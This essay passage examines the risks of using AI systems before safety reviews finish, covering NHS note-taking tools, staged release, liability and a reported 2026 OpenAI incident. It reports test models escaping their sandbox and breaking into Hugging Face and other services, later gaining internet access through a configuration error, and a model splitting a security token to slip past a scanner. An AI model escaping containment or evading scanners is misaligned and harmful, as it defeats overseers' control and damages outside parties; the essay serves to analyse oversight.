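In June 2025, NHS England warned that doctors were widely using AI tools that listen to consultations and write notes, even though some of these tools did not meet NHS standards. It said that using the non-compliant tools put patients' safety and data at risk. The NHS already required a safety case from both the manufacturer and the organisation deploying such a tool, but some suppliers had approached NHS organisations directly without meeting the requirements.

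Finished reviews would have reduced some of the risk. These tools can omit things a patient said or add things they didn't, and a clinician who compared a few hundred notes with recordings would probably have found the most common mistakes. A hospital could also have decided who would check each note and what should happen when a doctor was too busy. But a review can't protect patients if a doctor uses a tool without asking whether it has been reviewed, so NHS organisations also needed a list of acceptable tools and a way to block the others.

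### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that staff were testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation.

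A review before release would have come too late because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards during development only when a model reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. A reviewer could therefore have checked the tests against the framework and found nothing wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed.

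A review of the tests themselves had a much better chance of catching the problem. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that in late May it had seen models escaping their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and had let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. An outsider who read the test logs in June would probably have found some of the same signs and asked why the tests were still running.

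*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before the incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. They might also have ignored a reviewer who had no power to stop the tests. OpenAI's September guidelines would give each senior reviewer a veto over a training run, which is an improvement, but those reviewers are senior leaders who may feel the same pressure to meet release dates.

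The incident disrupted OpenAI's training plans for months. In addition to the two-week training pause and the hold on its largest run, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. In mid-August, many projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority.

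The slowdown also covered Astra, which had no part in the incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to wait with Astra, but in May it had carried on after seeing models escape.

Even after the August repairs, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training and internal use on 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The executives had hurried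 the tests to protect release dates, but the rush helped cause a longer delay than a short halt in May might have.

### What early use does to the review

Using a system before its review is complete tends to shift the burden of proof from the developer to the reviewer. Once people depend on the system, the reviewer is usually expected to find a problem bad enough to justify withdrawing it, instead of the developer having to show that it is safe enough to release. A gap in the safety argument that would have delayed a launch by a month rarely seems serious enough to withdraw a product that a million customers use.

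It also becomes harder for a reviewer to reject the system. Rejecting an unreleased system delays some income, but rejecting one already in use interrupts customers' work, embarrasses whoever approved the launch and may give injured people grounds to sue. Even without any threats, these consequences can influence a reviewer who hopes to be invited back.

Findings that arrive late are also harder to act on. METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10 per cent of activity to nearly all of it. The model was already in public use, and the recommendation had no deadline. Anthropic could still adopt it for this model or the next, but METR had no way to delay the release until Anthropic did so.

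Early use can also improve a review, because it gives reviewers records of what real users asked and what went wrong. These records are better evidence than a developer's guesses. Reviewers should still write down their view of the safety argument before they look at the records. Otherwise, a few weeks without problems may lead them to overlook a gap in the argument that those weeks didn't test.

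### Who faces the risk, and who pays

The people who face the risk often had no part in the decision to use the system. Herzberg was crossing a road, and Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test. A patient may agree to let a program take notes without knowing that nobody has checked it. Telling users that a review is unfinished is only part of a developer's duty. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines call for telling affected outsiders about a serious incident as soon as possible and publishing the findings after the investigation. This helps outsiders limit the damage, but they learn about the risk only after the incident.

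Withdrawing a system can also harm its users. A clinic that has used the note-taking program for two months may have booked shorter appointments or hired fewer typists. If the reviewers find the fault on day 60, the clinic has to return to a way of working it has already started to dismantle, and its managers may press the company to leave the program running.

Legal blame does not always fall where a safety engineer would put it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family, although the NTSB traced much of the danger to the company's decisions. The only person convicted was the safety driver, whom Uber had relied on to make up for those decisions. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

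Organisations that adopt an unreviewed system can be liable too. In its April 2025 guidance on note-taking tools, NHS England warned NHS organisations that they might still be liable for claims arising from the use of these tools. A hospital that skipped its own safety case would find it hard to argue in court that it had taken reasonable care.

If a company releases a system before answering a reviewer's warning and the predicted accident happens, the injured person's lawyers can show that the company knew about the danger. This may lead some companies not to commission a review, which is dangerous and also a poor legal strategy, because courts can ask what a careful developer would have found. The strategy is even weaker under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured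 person need not prove carelessness. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, but that will be hard to prove if a reviewer finds the defect by ordinary methods two months after launch.

### The case for early release

Some evidence comes only from real use. Testers can't fully predict what customers will ask, how people will adapt to a system or what it will do over weeks of work. A review completed before release can also examine the wrong uses, because the developer has had to guess how people will use the system.

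OpenAI, for example, reported that a model built to work for long periods often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one internal evaluation, it looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In another incident, it split up a security token, a kind of digital key, so that a scanner would not recognise it, and wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who checked the approval system one action at a time might well have passed that system.

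OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safeguards based on what it had seen. The company argues that lessons from early use can improve tests and safeguards "before access expands". The episode supports that argument, but only for limited access. If OpenAI had made the same discovery after a public release, the model would have had far more opportunities to do harm and would have been harder to stop.

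Early use may also be right when the alternative is worse, as it might be for the hospital with the triage assistant during an epidemic. Early use has to be compared with what the hospital would otherwise do, including simpler measures such as calling in retired nurses, and someone other than the developer should check the figures.

### Conditions that make it defensible

A developer who wants to release a system before the review is complete should first limit how many people can use it. The company with the note-taking program could start with 500 uses a day. After 30,000 uses without a serious incident, it could allow 5,000 a day, and after another 300,000 uses without one, 50,000 a day. The first stage would probably reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, and the second a fault that occurs once in 100,000. If nobody stopped the program early, each fault would cause about three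 incidents during the stage that revealed it. This works only for faults that occur more or less at random. The company would learn little from staged access about an attacker or a model that waits for the full release.

The company also has to notice the incidents. A missing allergy may do no harm until another doctor prescribes the wrong drug weeks later, perhaps without anyone connecting the two. If the company hears about only half of the incidents, the pilot's chance of revealing the fault falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Clinicians could instead compare a sample of notes with the recordings every day, which would catch missing allergies before they cause harm. Monitoring should also cover the systems that look least dangerous, as OpenAI learned in July.

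Every open finding needs an owner, a deadline and an automatic consequence for missing it. If the company has not fixed the missing allergies by day 30, access could drop back to 500 uses a day. Permission to run the program could expire on day 60 unless the reviewers have reported and somebody with authority has accepted the remaining doubts. An expiry date puts the burden of proof back on the developer. Without one, the company can leave a finding open indefinitely and keep selling the product.

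Finally, the company needs a tested way to withdraw the program. It could switch the program off at one clinic for a morning and see whether the doctors can still write notes, find the old ones and finish on time. It should also time the shutdown, because at 50,000 uses a day, each hour of delay adds about 2,000 notes. Someone outside the sales team should have the authority to order a shutdown without first proving that the program caused the harm. If the company cannot pass this test or plans to publish the weights, it should wait until the review is complete.
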